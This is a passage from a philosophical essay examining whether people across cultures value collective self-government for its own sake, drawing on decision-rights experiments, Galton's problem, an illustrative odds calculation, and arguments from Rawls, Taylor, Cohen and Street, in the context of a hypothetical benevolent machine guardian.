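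So people within one Chinese workplace differed from each other in the same way that Americans and Chinese did. In the second and third studies, a person's attitude to hierarchy predicted their reaction to voice, and nationality did not improve the prediction once the researchers took that attitude into account. In the first study, attitude and nationality overlapped too much to separate their effects. The cultural effect was also small, explaining only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation between people in these three studies. It did not appear in two earlier studies by Lind, Tyler and Huo, cited by Brockner and colleagues, in which voice and fairness were linked as strongly in cultures with high power distance as in those with low.

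These results are weaker evidence about self-government than they seem. The manager who consults still "makes the final decision" after listening, so the participants were comparing a boss who listens with one who does not. The guardian in the good guardian case already listens. Employees may also like being consulted because they expect it to produce better decisions. The most these studies establish is that people in several cultures want at least a hearing, and that some do not need much more from a boss.

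### The price of a decision

Economists have come closest to measuring final value, which they call intrinsic value. Bartling, Fehr and Herz devised a two-part method in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014).

In the first part, one player, the principal, can choose between two risky projects herself or pass the decision to another player, the agent. In one version of the game, the principal's favourite project pays her 220 points and the agent 190 if it succeeds, and the agent's favourite pays the reverse. If a project fails, each gets 100. Whoever decides also chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the project's percentage chance of success, and pays for that effort. The principal names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision. She does best by naming the level at which she would be equally happy to keep the decision or hand it over.

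If she keeps the decision and makes an effort of 50, which costs 25 points, she has an even chance of 195 or 75, or 135 on average. If she will hand over only to an agent who makes an effort of at least 60, handing over at that minimum gives her a 60 per cent chance of 190 and a 40 per cent chance of 100, or 154 on average.

In the second part, she sees these two gambles among many others, without learning where they came from, and says what sure sum she would accept in place of each. If only money mattered to her, she would price them equally, because she was indifferent between them in the first part. If she prices them at their average payoffs, she values the second at 19 points more. That difference is the compensation she had demanded for giving up the decision. Her attitude to risk cannot explain the difference, because it affects both prices. Her preference for one project cannot explain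 it either, because the gambles already include that preference.

The Swiss participants valued deciding at about 27 points. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment with the original instructions and found no significant difference from the first results.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, took it to two universities' cities in France and two in Japan, with 142 principals in France and 132 in Japan, all students. They also varied who would decide if the principal did not. Sometimes it was another student, sometimes a computer program with nobody else affected, and sometimes a program acting for a student who had no say. These are the average values, in points, that principals put on keeping the decision:

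| Who would decide instead | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Another student | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A program, with nobody else affected | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| A program acting for another student | 42.4 | 31.4 |

Of the principals, 89 per cent valued making the decision above its worth in money. The sums were small, about a euro for 40 points, but they came to between 13 and 25 per cent of what the gambles were worth. To test whether people simply thought their own hand brought luck, the researchers offered them the chance to pay to stop a pair of rolling dice themselves. Adjusting for their answers barely changed the results, so that belief alone does not explain them.

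Comparing the rows separates three motives. A principal who faces only a program can neither escape another person's will nor exercise power over anyone, so the second row reflects only her wish to carry out her own decision, which Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance. It was the only motive they could detect reliably in either country. They were surprised that avoiding another person's interference added nothing. If anything, the Japanese students preferred that a person rather than a program decide, and demanded about half as much to give way to a fellow student as to a program.

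This result is the best evidence that people outside the West value deciding for its own sake, and it counts against the idea that people object only to being controlled by other humans. The program chose its effort at random, so it is a poor stand-in for a wise machine. But it could take over only if its effort reached the principal's own minimum, so a principal who kept control was refusing a machine that met her standard.

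The reasons for this result are less settled. In 2017, Neri and Rommeswinkel used a different design and found that people did care about independence from others, but not about power. In a 2020 laboratory study by Le Lec and Tarroux, people even valued a menu of options less than its best item alone, perhaps because they feared choosing badly.

### More options for someone else

A much larger study, *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025), tested the value of freedom without asking people to decide anything for themselves. It surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared the hospitals open to two imaginary men. Each hospital had scores for staff quality and comfort, and participants knew that the choice of hospital would not affect the men's health.

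Participants said which of two men had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which man had the better insurance plan. On this test, someone values freedom for its own sake if she prefers the plan with more choice even though its best hospital is no better. Of the participants who faced such a case, 85 per cent preferred the plan with more choice at least once, and they did so in 48 per cent of such cases. When the best hospital in the plan with more choice was worse, 34 per cent still preferred that plan at least once. The pattern was very similar across the ten countries.

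One limit is that when the extra hospital was terrible, more people preferred the plan without it than with it, as they would if they worried that Mr Green might pick it. A more serious limit for the present question is that freedom of choice concerns how many options someone has, while authorship concerns who decides what those options are. Most of these respondents would approve if a good guardian offered everyone a long list of hospitals.

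### Rules imposed and rules voted for

The experiments so far concern one person's choices, but Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) studied a group's choice of its own rules. American students played a two-player game in which each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Partway through, groups of four voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperative partner. A computer then randomly either followed the vote or ignored it and made the decision itself. So some groups got the fine because they had voted for it, and others because the computer imposed it.

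Groups that vote for a fine probably contain more cooperative people to begin with, so without the random step their better behaviour would not show that voting had any effect. That step let Dal Bó and his colleagues compare people who had voted the same way, some of whom had the fine because their group chose it and others because it was assigned at random. The fine increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it.

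Björn Vollan and colleagues (2017) made a related comparison in China, using a game in which people decide how much to contribute to a common good. Unlike in the United States, imposed rules worked at least as well as rules that participants had voted for. The researchers connected this with the authoritarian values that some participants held.

Both experiments measured how well people cooperate under a rule, so they don't establish that Americans value self-government and Chinese people do not. Players learn from a vote that most of the others want to cooperate, which gives each of them a selfish reason to risk cooperating too. An imposed rule could have the same effect where people are used to taking a rule from above as a sign that others will comply. Voted rules could also work worse than imposed ones among people who strongly value voting, if the losing side resents the result. The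 two studies do undermine an instrumental argument for self-government, that people everywhere will follow rules better if they made them.

### Autonomy without independence

Iyengar and Lepper's results seem to conflict with self-determination theory, a line of research that finds a need for autonomy in every culture. Despite its name, the theory concerns the motives of individuals, not the rights of peoples.

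Self-determination theorists say a person acts autonomously when she endorses what she does, and independently when she does it without relying on others. A man who takes over his father's shop because he believes in keeping it in the family is autonomous but not independent, while a teenager whose parents throw him out becomes independent against his will. People often come to endorse what they do by choosing it themselves, but they can also endorse what someone else chose for them. An Asian American girl who worked happily at the anagrams her mother had picked may have been as autonomous as an Anglo American girl who picked her own.

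Valery Chirkov, Richard Ryan and colleagues (2003) asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various cultural practices, some individualist and some collectivist. The possible reasons ranged from pressure by others, through guilt, to believing in the practice. In all four countries, people who endorsed the practices they followed reported greater well-being, whichever kind of practice it was. The evidence is correlational, so contented people may find it easier to endorse their customs.

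Autonomy in this sense is the best candidate for something that people value everywhere, but it does not require people to decide together how they will live. People who understood a good guardian's arrangements, agreed with them and lived by them wholeheartedly would be autonomous even though they had decided nothing. People under the subtler guardians that Mencius and Laozi admired would not be, because they do not know who is shaping them and cannot endorse an arrangement they have never noticed.

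People in all four countries also endorsed practices that treat people as equals more readily than practices that rank them. Guardianship ranks the guardian above everyone else, so its subjects may find it harder to accept fully, even where they are used to hierarchy. They could still come to accept it fully, and in the good guardian case, any unhappiness this difficulty causes already counts against the guardian.

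### From a pair of students to humanity

These experiments involved small sums, imaginary managers and mostly students, which are ordinary weaknesses that larger studies could fix. The harder problem is that what people value in these experiments may not exist for a very large group.

Principals in France and Japan paid to have their own decision carried out, but a single voter among eight billion would almost never decide the outcome. If self-reliance is the reason people value deciding, a fair world election would give each person hardly more of it than a good guardian would, and these results offer little support for collective self-authorship. The case for collective self-authorship depends on people valuing the fact that "we" decided, including when the decision went against them.

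Buffat and colleagues tested whether groups value making their own decisions, but only with groups of two. They asked pairs of players to agree through an online chat on whether to keep a decision. On average, the pairs valued deciding about as much as individuals did. But pairs who communicated well put little or no value on it, while pairs who disagreed and disliked the process valued it about five times as much. Harmonious pairs may have stopped caring who decides, which would be discouraging, or they may have calculated better. Because the researchers sorted the pairs partly by what the players said afterwards, the study can't show whether conflict caused the difference. The players were also strangers with no shared life to govern.

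In Iyengar and Lepper's studies, Asian American children were content to let their mother or peers choose for them, but much less content to let a stranger choose. Decisions by all of humanity are made mostly by strangers, and a machine guardian would also be a stranger. Which of the two people would accept more easily may depend on whom they come to see as part of their own group. A family might see a machine that had served it well for twenty years that way more readily than a parliament on another continent.

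Outside the laboratory, many people take part in decisions they cannot expect to change. About 642 million people voted in India's 2024 general election, many of them in great heat, though none could reasonably expect to settle the result. If they cared only about the result, most would have had little reason to vote, so many must have had other reasons. Some may have voted out of loyalty to a party or caste, others from a sense of duty or a wish to be counted. Only the wish to be counted is close to valuing collective self-authorship, and nobody has yet found a way to measure it separately.

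## Would agreement across cultures show that the ideal survives reflection?

If someone found a way to measure whether people value humanity's self-determination for its own sake, and people in every country turned out to, that would show who holds the ideal now. It would not show that the ideal is stable on reflection, because people can share an attitude that none of them has examined.

Almost every literate civilisation once agreed that wives should obey their husbands. Aristotle and Mencius lived at the same time, at opposite ends of a continent, and knew nothing of each other. Aristotle thought that men are naturally fitter to command than women, and Mencius called obedience the proper way for wives. An ancient Indian law book, traditionally credited to the sage Manu, held that a woman should never be independent. Someone comparing these traditions fifteen centuries ago could hardly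 have found a moral doctrine with wider support. The doctrine has since held up badly against the facts about what women can do and the objections that women made once they could publish them.

A person who answers a pollster in half a minute has not tested a conviction by reflecting on it. Philosophers test theirs more thoroughly, but only against objections that somebody around them has thought of. Huang Zongxi never had to answer an argument for giving farmers the vote, so his failure to propose it was not a considered rejection.

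### Other causes of agreement

Agreement across cultures is evidence of the ideal's stability under reflection only if people would be less likely to agree on an unstable one. Several causes could make them agree whether or not the ideal is stable.

Evolution is an obvious possible explanation for agreement across cultures. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected reports on small foraging societies and found that their members commonly joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. They mocked him, ignored his orders, moved away from him and occasionally killed him. If human beings evolved to resent bosses, people everywhere will dislike the thought of a ruler they cannot remove. But a preference that evolution gave everyone may not survive reflection. People everywhere like sugar, for example, and many wish on reflection that they liked it less. Evolution also doesn't clearly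 favour the ideal, because people gladly defer to those whose skill they admire, and a good guardian is more like a respected hunter than a bully.

Even a conviction that the whole species shares might be an accident. Natural selection did not favour true moral beliefs as such, and some philosophers have tried to debunk morality on that ground. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Andreas Mogensen (2014) argues that these attempts fail but that a different argument succeeds. Human morality may reflect arbitrary facts of ancestry, just as whales have horizontal tails, unlike fish, because they descend from land mammals. Darwin similarly wrote that if people lived as hive-bees do, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. An intelligent species descended from something like bees might find a good guardian entirely natural.

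People can also agree because they learned from one another. For example, most of the delegates who voted for self-determination in 1960 had read the same charters. Or they may agree because they now live in similar ways. Someone who goes to school, earns a wage and can move to another town gets used to making decisions that her grandparents left to their elders. This might help her see something that matters, or it might only adapt her to life as a wage earner. One could find out by checking whether people still wanted to make their own decisions after their circumstances changed, for instance if machines did most of the work.

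Finally, people in different cultures may agree only on the words. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) discusses a disagreement over human dignity, which the American political scientist Jack Donnelly had proposed as a value that all cultures share. Yasuaki Onuma, a Japanese scholar of international law, replied that "dignity" is itself a favourite term of the Western philosophers who developed human rights, and suggested the pursuit of spiritual and material well-being instead. Taylor thinks that "dignity" might be too bound to one culture and "well-being" too vague. Agreement on well-being would not show support for collective self-authorship, since a good guardian provides well-being by definition. Two people could both endorse well-being, and even dignity, and still disagree completely about whether to accept a guardian.

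### Galton's problem

Cultures learn from one another, which raises a difficulty that anthropologists have known about since the nineteenth century. In 1888 Edward Tylor read a paper in London comparing the marriage customs of more than three hundred societies to find which ones occurred together more often than chance would predict. Francis Galton, the statistician chairing the meeting, asked how many of the cases were independent. *Parasites and politics* recounts his point that if several societies took a custom from a common source, they are, in his words, duplicate copies of the original. Counting them separately is like finding the same wrong answer in four exam papers and concluding that the question is hard, when three of the pupils copied from the fourth.

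Researchers still neglect the problem. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, estimated how much nations resemble each other because of shared cultural ancestry, using how closely related their languages are. Tonga and Tuvalu, for example, are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but have similar customs because both inherited them from one Polynesian population. Ancestry accounted for roughly half of the differences between countries on a scale from traditional to secular values, and roughly four-fifths on a scale from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Researchers often use both scales to compare countries.

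Claessens and his colleagues then simulated data for 236 nations in which two traits had no effect on each other. An ordinary regression should show a false connection in about 5% of such trials. It showed one in up to 77% of trials when neighbouring nations strongly resembled each other in both traits, and in up to 36% when the resemblance came from ancestry. Yet only four of the fifty highly cited studies of cultural values that they reviewed attempted to correct for this.

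Studies often count Italy and Spain as two independent cases, though about 80% of their vocabulary overlaps. Treating related cultures as independent has produced misleading correlations. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* takes its title from one such accidental connection. A better-known example is the claim that disease makes societies politically conservative, which is based on a correlation across cultures. *From Text to Thought* reports that this correlation is no longer significant once researchers control for shared language families and regions.

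Few of the major traditions of thought about rulers developed independently. Jews, Christians and Muslims trace their faiths to Abraham, and Aquinas read Ibn Sina, Ibn Rushd and Maimonides. Confucians and Daoists argued with each other in the same language. Buddhism reached China only around the first century CE, so early India and early China are probably the best pair of independent cases outside Europe. Writers in both places believed that a ruler owes the people good government, which the good guardian provides.

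The thinkers who come closer to collective self-authorship are mostly modern, and knew European thought well. Mou Zongsan translated Kant into Chinese, and Ambedkar studied in New York and London. So hardly anyone in these traditions stated the ideal until the traditions were no longer independent. Humayun Kabir, an Indian poet and politician who had studied at Oxford, thought that this independence had already ended by the late 1940s. In his answer to a UNESCO survey on human rights, which The UNESCO Courier quotes, he wrote that the days of closed systems of "divergent civilizations" were "gone for good".

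Agreement on an idea that people learned from others can still be evidence for it, though. Smallpox inoculation spread to Europe from Asia and Africa, and its spread is good evidence that it worked, because people could see how many of the inoculated died. Similarly, people who adopt an idea into their tradition after arguing about it have done more than copy it. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) gives a related warning that a routine statistical correction for connections between nations can remove a bias, do nothing or introduce a new one, depending on what connects them. Researchers therefore need a view of how the connection works before they apply the correction.

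### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers, since nobody knows the real ones, shows how much independence matters. Suppose the ideal has an even chance of being stable on reflection, and any given tradition has a 0.8 probability of agreeing with it if it is stable and a 0.4 probability if it is not.

If a culture has a 0.8 probability of agreeing when the ideal is stable and 0.4 when it is not, one agreement doubles the odds that the ideal is stable, from 1:1 to 2:1. Four independent agreements raise them to 16:1, a probability of about 94%. If the four are copies of one source, the last three would have agreed whether or not the ideal is stable, so the odds stay at 2:1, or 67%. A dissent is three times as likely if the ideal is not stable, so it divides the odds by three. Three independent agreements and one independent dissent therefore give odds of 8:3, or 73%.

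| Evidence (illustrative) | Odds that the ideal is stable | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent agreements | 16:1 | 94% |
| Four agreements, where each of the last three had an even chance of being a copy of the first | about 4:1 | 81% |
| Three independent agreements, one dissent | 8:3 | 73% |
| Four copies of one source | 2:1 | 67% |
| Four independent agreements, if traditions would agree with an unstable ideal with probability 0.7 | about 1.7:1 | 63% |

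Mixed views among independent traditions are therefore slightly better evidence that the ideal survives reflection than unanimity among traditions that copied one another. This goes against the habit of treating a single dissenting culture as a problem for the ideal.

The last row covers a different problem from Galton's. The four traditions never met, but something else, such as an evolved resentment of bosses, would have led most of them to agree even if the ideal did not survive reflection. Raising the 0.4 to 0.7 weakens the evidence more than treating every tradition as a copy does, since three agreements and a dissent then barely change the odds. The old consensus about wives suggests that 0.7 may not be too high for questions on which the writers had something to gain.

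The calculation also assumes that every tradition has answered yes or no, but most have done neither. Laozi never encountered the idea of humanity choosing among several possible futures, so he neither accepted nor rejected it. Such silence doesn't change the odds, so only clear answers about collective self-authorship count, and there may be no more than one or two that people reached independently.

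### Agreeing without agreeing why

People in different cultures might agree on a rule without sharing the value that leads some of them to accept it. The philosopher John Rawls made this possibility central to *Political Liberalism* (1993). He asked how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality could support the same constitution, and answered that each could find reasons for it within their own beliefs. He called this an overlapping consensus and contrasted it with a truce, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. They tolerated each other only where neither could win, so toleration was liable to end when one side grew stronger. In an overlapping consensus, each side would keep to the rules even if it gained the power to break them.

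Rawls was thinking of citizens of one democratic country. Taylor proposed something similar for the whole world in a paper for a 1996 workshop in Bangkok, which he opened, according to the Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996). In an unforced consensus, people with incompatible views of God and human nature would agree on norms of conduct, and each group would justify them in its own way. Taylor credits the idea to Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who wrote the introduction to UNESCO's survey. Maritain was certain that only his own justification of human rights had a firm foundation in truth, but he thought he could still agree about practice with people who were just as certain of an opposed justification. He liked to tell of a meeting where champions of violently opposed ideologies had drawn up a list of rights. When someone expressed surprise,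 they explained that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

Taylor distinguishes two roles that rights have come to play in the West. They are a legal device, already important in medieval Europe, that treats a protection as something like a person's property. If I have a right to life, the law forbids others to kill me, and I also have a part in enforcing that protection and can in principle waive it. Since the seventeenth century, rights have also been the basis of a philosophy in which individuals have rights before society exists and government needs their consent. Critics such as Lee Kuan Yew tend to object to the device and the philosophy together, but other societies could adopt one without the other. Taylor suspects that both would need changing. A longer version of the paper gives the example of reformers in Thailand who supported democracy and human rights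 from Buddhist premises, including the teaching that each person must take responsibility for his or her own enlightenment.

Suppose the world's traditions agreed that nobody, human or machine, may govern humanity unless people can remove them. Ambedkar could accept this because a free people does not give up its liberty out of gratitude, and Mou Zongsan because virtue in politics has to accept limits. Mawdudi could accept it for the community of believers, because God gave each of them a share in ruling. Zhuangzi would probably be reluctant to endorse any rule, but he might accept this one because no guardian knows what is good for everybody else. An ordinary voter might accept it because, in her experience, politicians do not improve in office.

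Suppose everyone became certain that a particular guardian would always govern well. The voter and Zhuangzi would lose their reasons for the rule, and Mawdudi would have to change his mind if God appointed the guardian. Only Ambedkar and perhaps Mou would still object. All five supported the rule, each for a different reason, and at most one or two of those reasons treated self-government as valuable in itself. So even universal support for the rule would be weak evidence that people value collective self-authorship for itself.

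This may not matter much in practice. A rule that people support for several unrelated reasons is hard to overthrow, because an argument that defeats one reason leaves the rest in place. Taylor would be content with such an agreement, and someone drafting a treaty about AI should be too. But if an agreement lasts only as long as nobody asks about the reasons for it, it cannot show that those reasons would survive reflection.

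It is also unclear how much self-rule a world consensus would include. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls imagined a Muslim country called Kazanistan, whose government consults every group and answers its objections but gives it no vote. He thought liberal countries should accept it as an equal. His principles protect each people's independence from outsiders while allowing a kind of guardianship at home, which is close to what the Asian governments at Bangkok had wanted.

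### "You would think otherwise if you had grown up elsewhere"

Critics of the ideal instead infer from disagreement across cultures that its supporters hold it only because they grew up in the West. Such claims are common in arguments about religion and politics. DiPaolo and Simpson, in *The Origin of Belief*, call them etiological challenges because they concern what caused a belief.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen turned the challenge into an argument in his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*. He imagines identical twin sisters, separated at birth, who become a devout Presbyterian and a devout Catholic. When they meet, each already knows the other's arguments and how to answer them. Each then realises that if she had been raised in her sister's place, she would now hold her sister's faith. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to go on believing as they do.

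Cohen's argument has three premises. First, it is not rational to believe one thing rather than its rival if you know you lack good reason to. Second, you lack good reason unless you can justifiably believe that your grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival view. Third, people can often come to see that they hold the beliefs they were raised with because of their upbringing, not because their grounds are better. It follows that such beliefs are irrational, though Cohen finds this hard to accept and is not sure the argument is sound.

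He says explicitly that the beliefs he has in mind have already survived their holders' reflection, so his argument is a problem for anyone who hopes reflection will answer the charge of parochialism. One twin might grow up in Chicago and think it would be a loss if a good guardian took over, while the other grows up in Shanghai and thinks, like Tongdong Bai, that government should be for the people but not by them. Both could read the same books and answer the same objections, and this reflection could make each of them more sophisticated without bringing their views closer together.

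The same problem arises in subjects that stir less emotion. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate studies because Europe sounded more exciting. At Oxford he came to believe that some statements are true solely because of what their words mean. Most philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard, where Willard Van Orman Quine taught, deny this. Cohen had worked hard on Quine's arguments before rejecting them, but he could not believe that students reasoning independently had just happened to divide by university.

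Philosophers have replied in several ways. Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, maintains that Cohen's argument is fallacious. Roger White pointed out in a 2010 article that the cause of a belief is often also a good reason for it. For example, remembering that a friend's baby is named Owen can both cause someone to believe the baby is a boy and give them good reason to believe it. White thought that being told "you just believe that because" usually gives a person little reason for doubt beyond the fact that others disagree. Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* begins from the feeling that where someone grew up does not bear on whether her beliefs are true. Vavova argues that such an influence should lower a person's confidence only if it gives her independent reason to think she is mistaken. Lacking independent proof of one's reliability is not enough to justify doubt,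 since nobody has such proof for all their beliefs at once.

Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a view close to White's, that if the accidents of upbringing undermine a belief, they do so because of what disagreement shows. This seems the most useful reply to the present question. When someone disagrees with me, I can usually suppose that she has overlooked something. I can no longer suppose this if I learn that we differ only in our upbringing. That accident matters because it removes my reason for dismissing her view, so it would matter much less if nobody disagreed with me.

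If Mogensen is right, the ideal's European origin is almost no evidence against it. A critic would have to find informed, careful people who grew up elsewhere and reject it. The critic must also apply the argument from upbringing to their own view. *The Problem of Contingency for Religious Belief* (Bogardus 2013) describes this argument as a problem "as old as the hills", and religious believers have long had an answer to one use of it. Alvin Plantinga observed that a person who thinks all religions are equally good would probably not think so if he had been born in medieval France. Similarly, someone who grew up in a sixteenth-century Spanish village would probably not believe that an ideal needs the assent of other cultures. This does not make the critic wrong, but both sides have to account for the influence of upbringing on their views.

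### Local discoveries and unfree dissent

Disagreement is not always troubling. Cohen uses the example of someone raised to believe that the earth is round. He need not worry that he would have thought it flat if he had grown up among flat-earthers, because his grounds are overwhelming. Somebody also has to discover a truth first, so people in one place may know it before people elsewhere do.

Moral discoveries can be local too. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote to their fellow Quakers to protest against slavery. Hardly any society then forbade it, and the Quakers who received the letter set it aside. A survey of opinion would have gone heavily against the four men. But they appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated, which slave owners in Pennsylvania already professed and Confucius had taught in much the same form. Their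 view began in one place but was not parochial, because they offered a reason that people elsewhere could accept.

Defenders of collective self-authorship need a reason of that kind, and their task is harder than the settlers'. They might start by pointing out that most adults would not want a kind uncle to manage their affairs permanently, even if he made better choices than they would, and then ask why a whole species should feel differently. A Confucian might answer that parents keep some authority over their grown children without insulting them. But he also expects the children to head their own households eventually, so the two sides share enough to have a debate.

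Dissent from the ideal can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The English philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that if people accept a justification of power only because that same power has led them to accept it, their acceptance does not support the justification. By his test, the loyalty of a Ming official who had studied the *Mencius* in an edition censored by the dynasty's founder is poor evidence for monarchy. The written record is biased too. Bao Jingyan's case against rulers survives only because an opponent quoted it, and peasants and women left almost no writing.

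Williams's test applies to the West as well. American schoolchildren learn, often from teachers the government pays, that government by the people is a sacred inheritance. Cohen remembered that the communists he grew up among sang their songs to gospel hymn tunes. People who sing together about the will of the people may come to believe in it for similar reasons.

Many dissenters also lacked information. No Song dynasty scholar knew of a large country that had governed itself by election for two centuries, and none had reason to ask whether humanity might one day choose to alter the human mind. But a defender who explains every disagreement by ignorance or fear makes the ideal impossible to refute, so she should say in advance what sort of dissent she would take seriously.

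Some of it would surely qualify. Bai knows Rawls's work thoroughly, writes in English for Western readers, and still thinks that most people should not have an equal share in power. The American philosopher Richard Arneson also dissents. He has argued for decades that democratic rights are justified only by their results, so nobody would have a complaint if a wiser arrangement produced better ones. That is not the view one would expect from his upbringing. His case weakens both the claim that people simply believe what their culture taught them and the claim that everyone who reflects freely will come to value self-government for itself.

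### Different stable values

Informed people might go on disagreeing however long they thought. According to the American philosopher Sharon Street, this need not mean that any of them has made a mistake. She thinks that nothing is valuable apart from the attitudes of creatures that value things. On her view, what people have reason to do depends on what follows from the values they start with, once they have their facts right and have removed the inconsistencies. People who start with different values may therefore reach different conclusions.

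Street accepts the strange consequences of her view. Philosophers have imagined a man who wants only to count blades of grass, and a Caligula who wants to torture others for fun and whose desires are perfectly consistent. Street thinks this Caligula would have reason to torture, though the rest of us would have excellent reasons to stop him. She adds that anyone that coherent and cruel would be far more alien than the real Caligula, whose values surely conflicted with one another.

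Street also argues against philosophers who think that some things are valuable whatever anyone cares about. There are countless possible coherent sets of values. If one of them is the true set, and nothing about how we came by ours makes it likely to be that one, then believing that we have it is like believing that we have won a lottery without hearing the result. Richard Chappell replies in *Moral lottery* (2011) that this depends on the odds. People who understand how a lottery works know that they should give each ticket the same chance, but Street has not shown that we should consider every possible set of values equally likely to be true. Someone who thinks that suffering is obviously worse than leaving a blade of grass uncounted will not consider them equally likely. The reply works best for values that seem obvious, and the final value of collective self-authorship is not one of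 them.

Kantians disagree with Street for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, they hold that moral reasons are rooted in our nature as rational agents, not in our interests or desires, and so bind every rational being. If they are right, people in Chicago and Shanghai who thought well enough would agree about morality. But Kantians use this argument to derive respect for each person's agency, and they would need a further argument to show that humanity as a whole must govern itself.

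Street treats an evolved dislike of domination as part of what human beings start from, whereas someone who believes in independent moral truths would find it a suspicious source for a moral belief. She thinks that any reasons people everywhere share come from human nature. Universal agreement would then be some evidence that the ideal is stable for human beings, though it would be no evidence about creatures with a different nature, such as bees. It would not be proof, because people also start with a love of comfort and a readiness to trust the competent, and without carrying out the reflection, nobody can tell which of these attitudes would give way to the others.

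Calling the ideal parochial also becomes less of a criticism. Given what each twin cares about most deeply, the one in Chicago might be right to oppose a good guardian and the one in Shanghai right to welcome one. But they cannot both have their way, as two people with different tastes in food can, because humanity either has a guardian or does not. If their values really are different and stable, further argument about what is valuable cannot settle the matter, and they would need an arrangement that both could accept for their own reasons, as in Taylor's unforced consensus.

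### Revision from within

Counting the traditions that endorse the ideal, with each weighted equally, leaves out most of what would help answer the question. It is more useful to know what happened when people inside a tradition criticised its view of who should rule, and whether they changed it.

The Catholic Church's change of position on religious freedom shows why. In 1864 Pope Pius IX listed among the errors of the age the claim that everyone is free to adopt the religion they judge to be true. In the 1950s the American Jesuit John Courtney Murray argued for religious freedom, and his superiors in Rome told him to stop writing about it. A few years later he helped draft the Second Vatican Council's 1965 declaration, which affirmed a right to religious freedom and based it on human dignity. The council drew on the Church's old teaching that nobody can be forced to believe, without concluding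 that all religions are equally true.

Upbringing cannot explain this change very well, since the bishops had grown up with the opposite doctrine. They knew the objections, because their own predecessors had written them. They argued from premises they already held, so other Catholics could check whether the conclusion followed. A conviction that survives this has passed something close to the test of reflection, while agreement between two traditions that have never argued about a question is at best an indirect sign that their shared view would pass it.

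A single revision can therefore be stronger evidence than several agreements. To extend the illustrative calculation, suppose a tradition that began by rejecting the ideal would come to accept it after long argument with probability 0.3 if the ideal is stable and 0.05 if it is not. One such case raises even odds to 6:1, or a probability of 86%, more than two independent agreements would.

People also revise their doctrines under outside pressure, for example because they have lost a war or want a loan. The Church had become readier to value religious freedom partly because communist governments were persecuting many Catholics. If outside pressure would have produced the change anyway, so that the 0.05 should be 0.2, the same case yields only 60%. Three things help to distinguish changes made for reasons from changes made under pressure. Revisers who suffered for their opinions, as Murray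 did, provide better evidence than those whose careers benefited. An argument from the tradition's own premises is better evidence than a declaration of loyalty to someone else's. It is also some evidence of a reasoned change if people keep the new view after the pressure has gone.

The Confucian democrats do fairly well by these standards, since Mou and Angle argue from what Mencius believed about virtue. Mou wrote in exile from a government that falsely called itself democratic, so nobody there was rewarding him for praising elections. But Mou's and Angle's arguments support limits on rulers and a share in politics for everyone more clearly than they support the final value of humanity's self-determination. Abou El Fadl's case for democracy in Islam is similar, since it rests on the fallibility of anyone who claims to speak for God.

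Bai and Daniel Bell, who know the arguments for democracy well, have also revised their views, but towards rule by merit. If revisions in favour of self-rule are evidence that the ideal is stable, these count against its stability, at least for some people. Any count of revisions has to include both kinds, and there are too few at present to settle much.

Traditions have also had very little time to revise their views, because most religious and philosophical thinkers began to consider a machine that might govern humanity well only in the past few years. The Catholic Church took a century to change its position on religious freedom, which people had been demanding since the Reformation.
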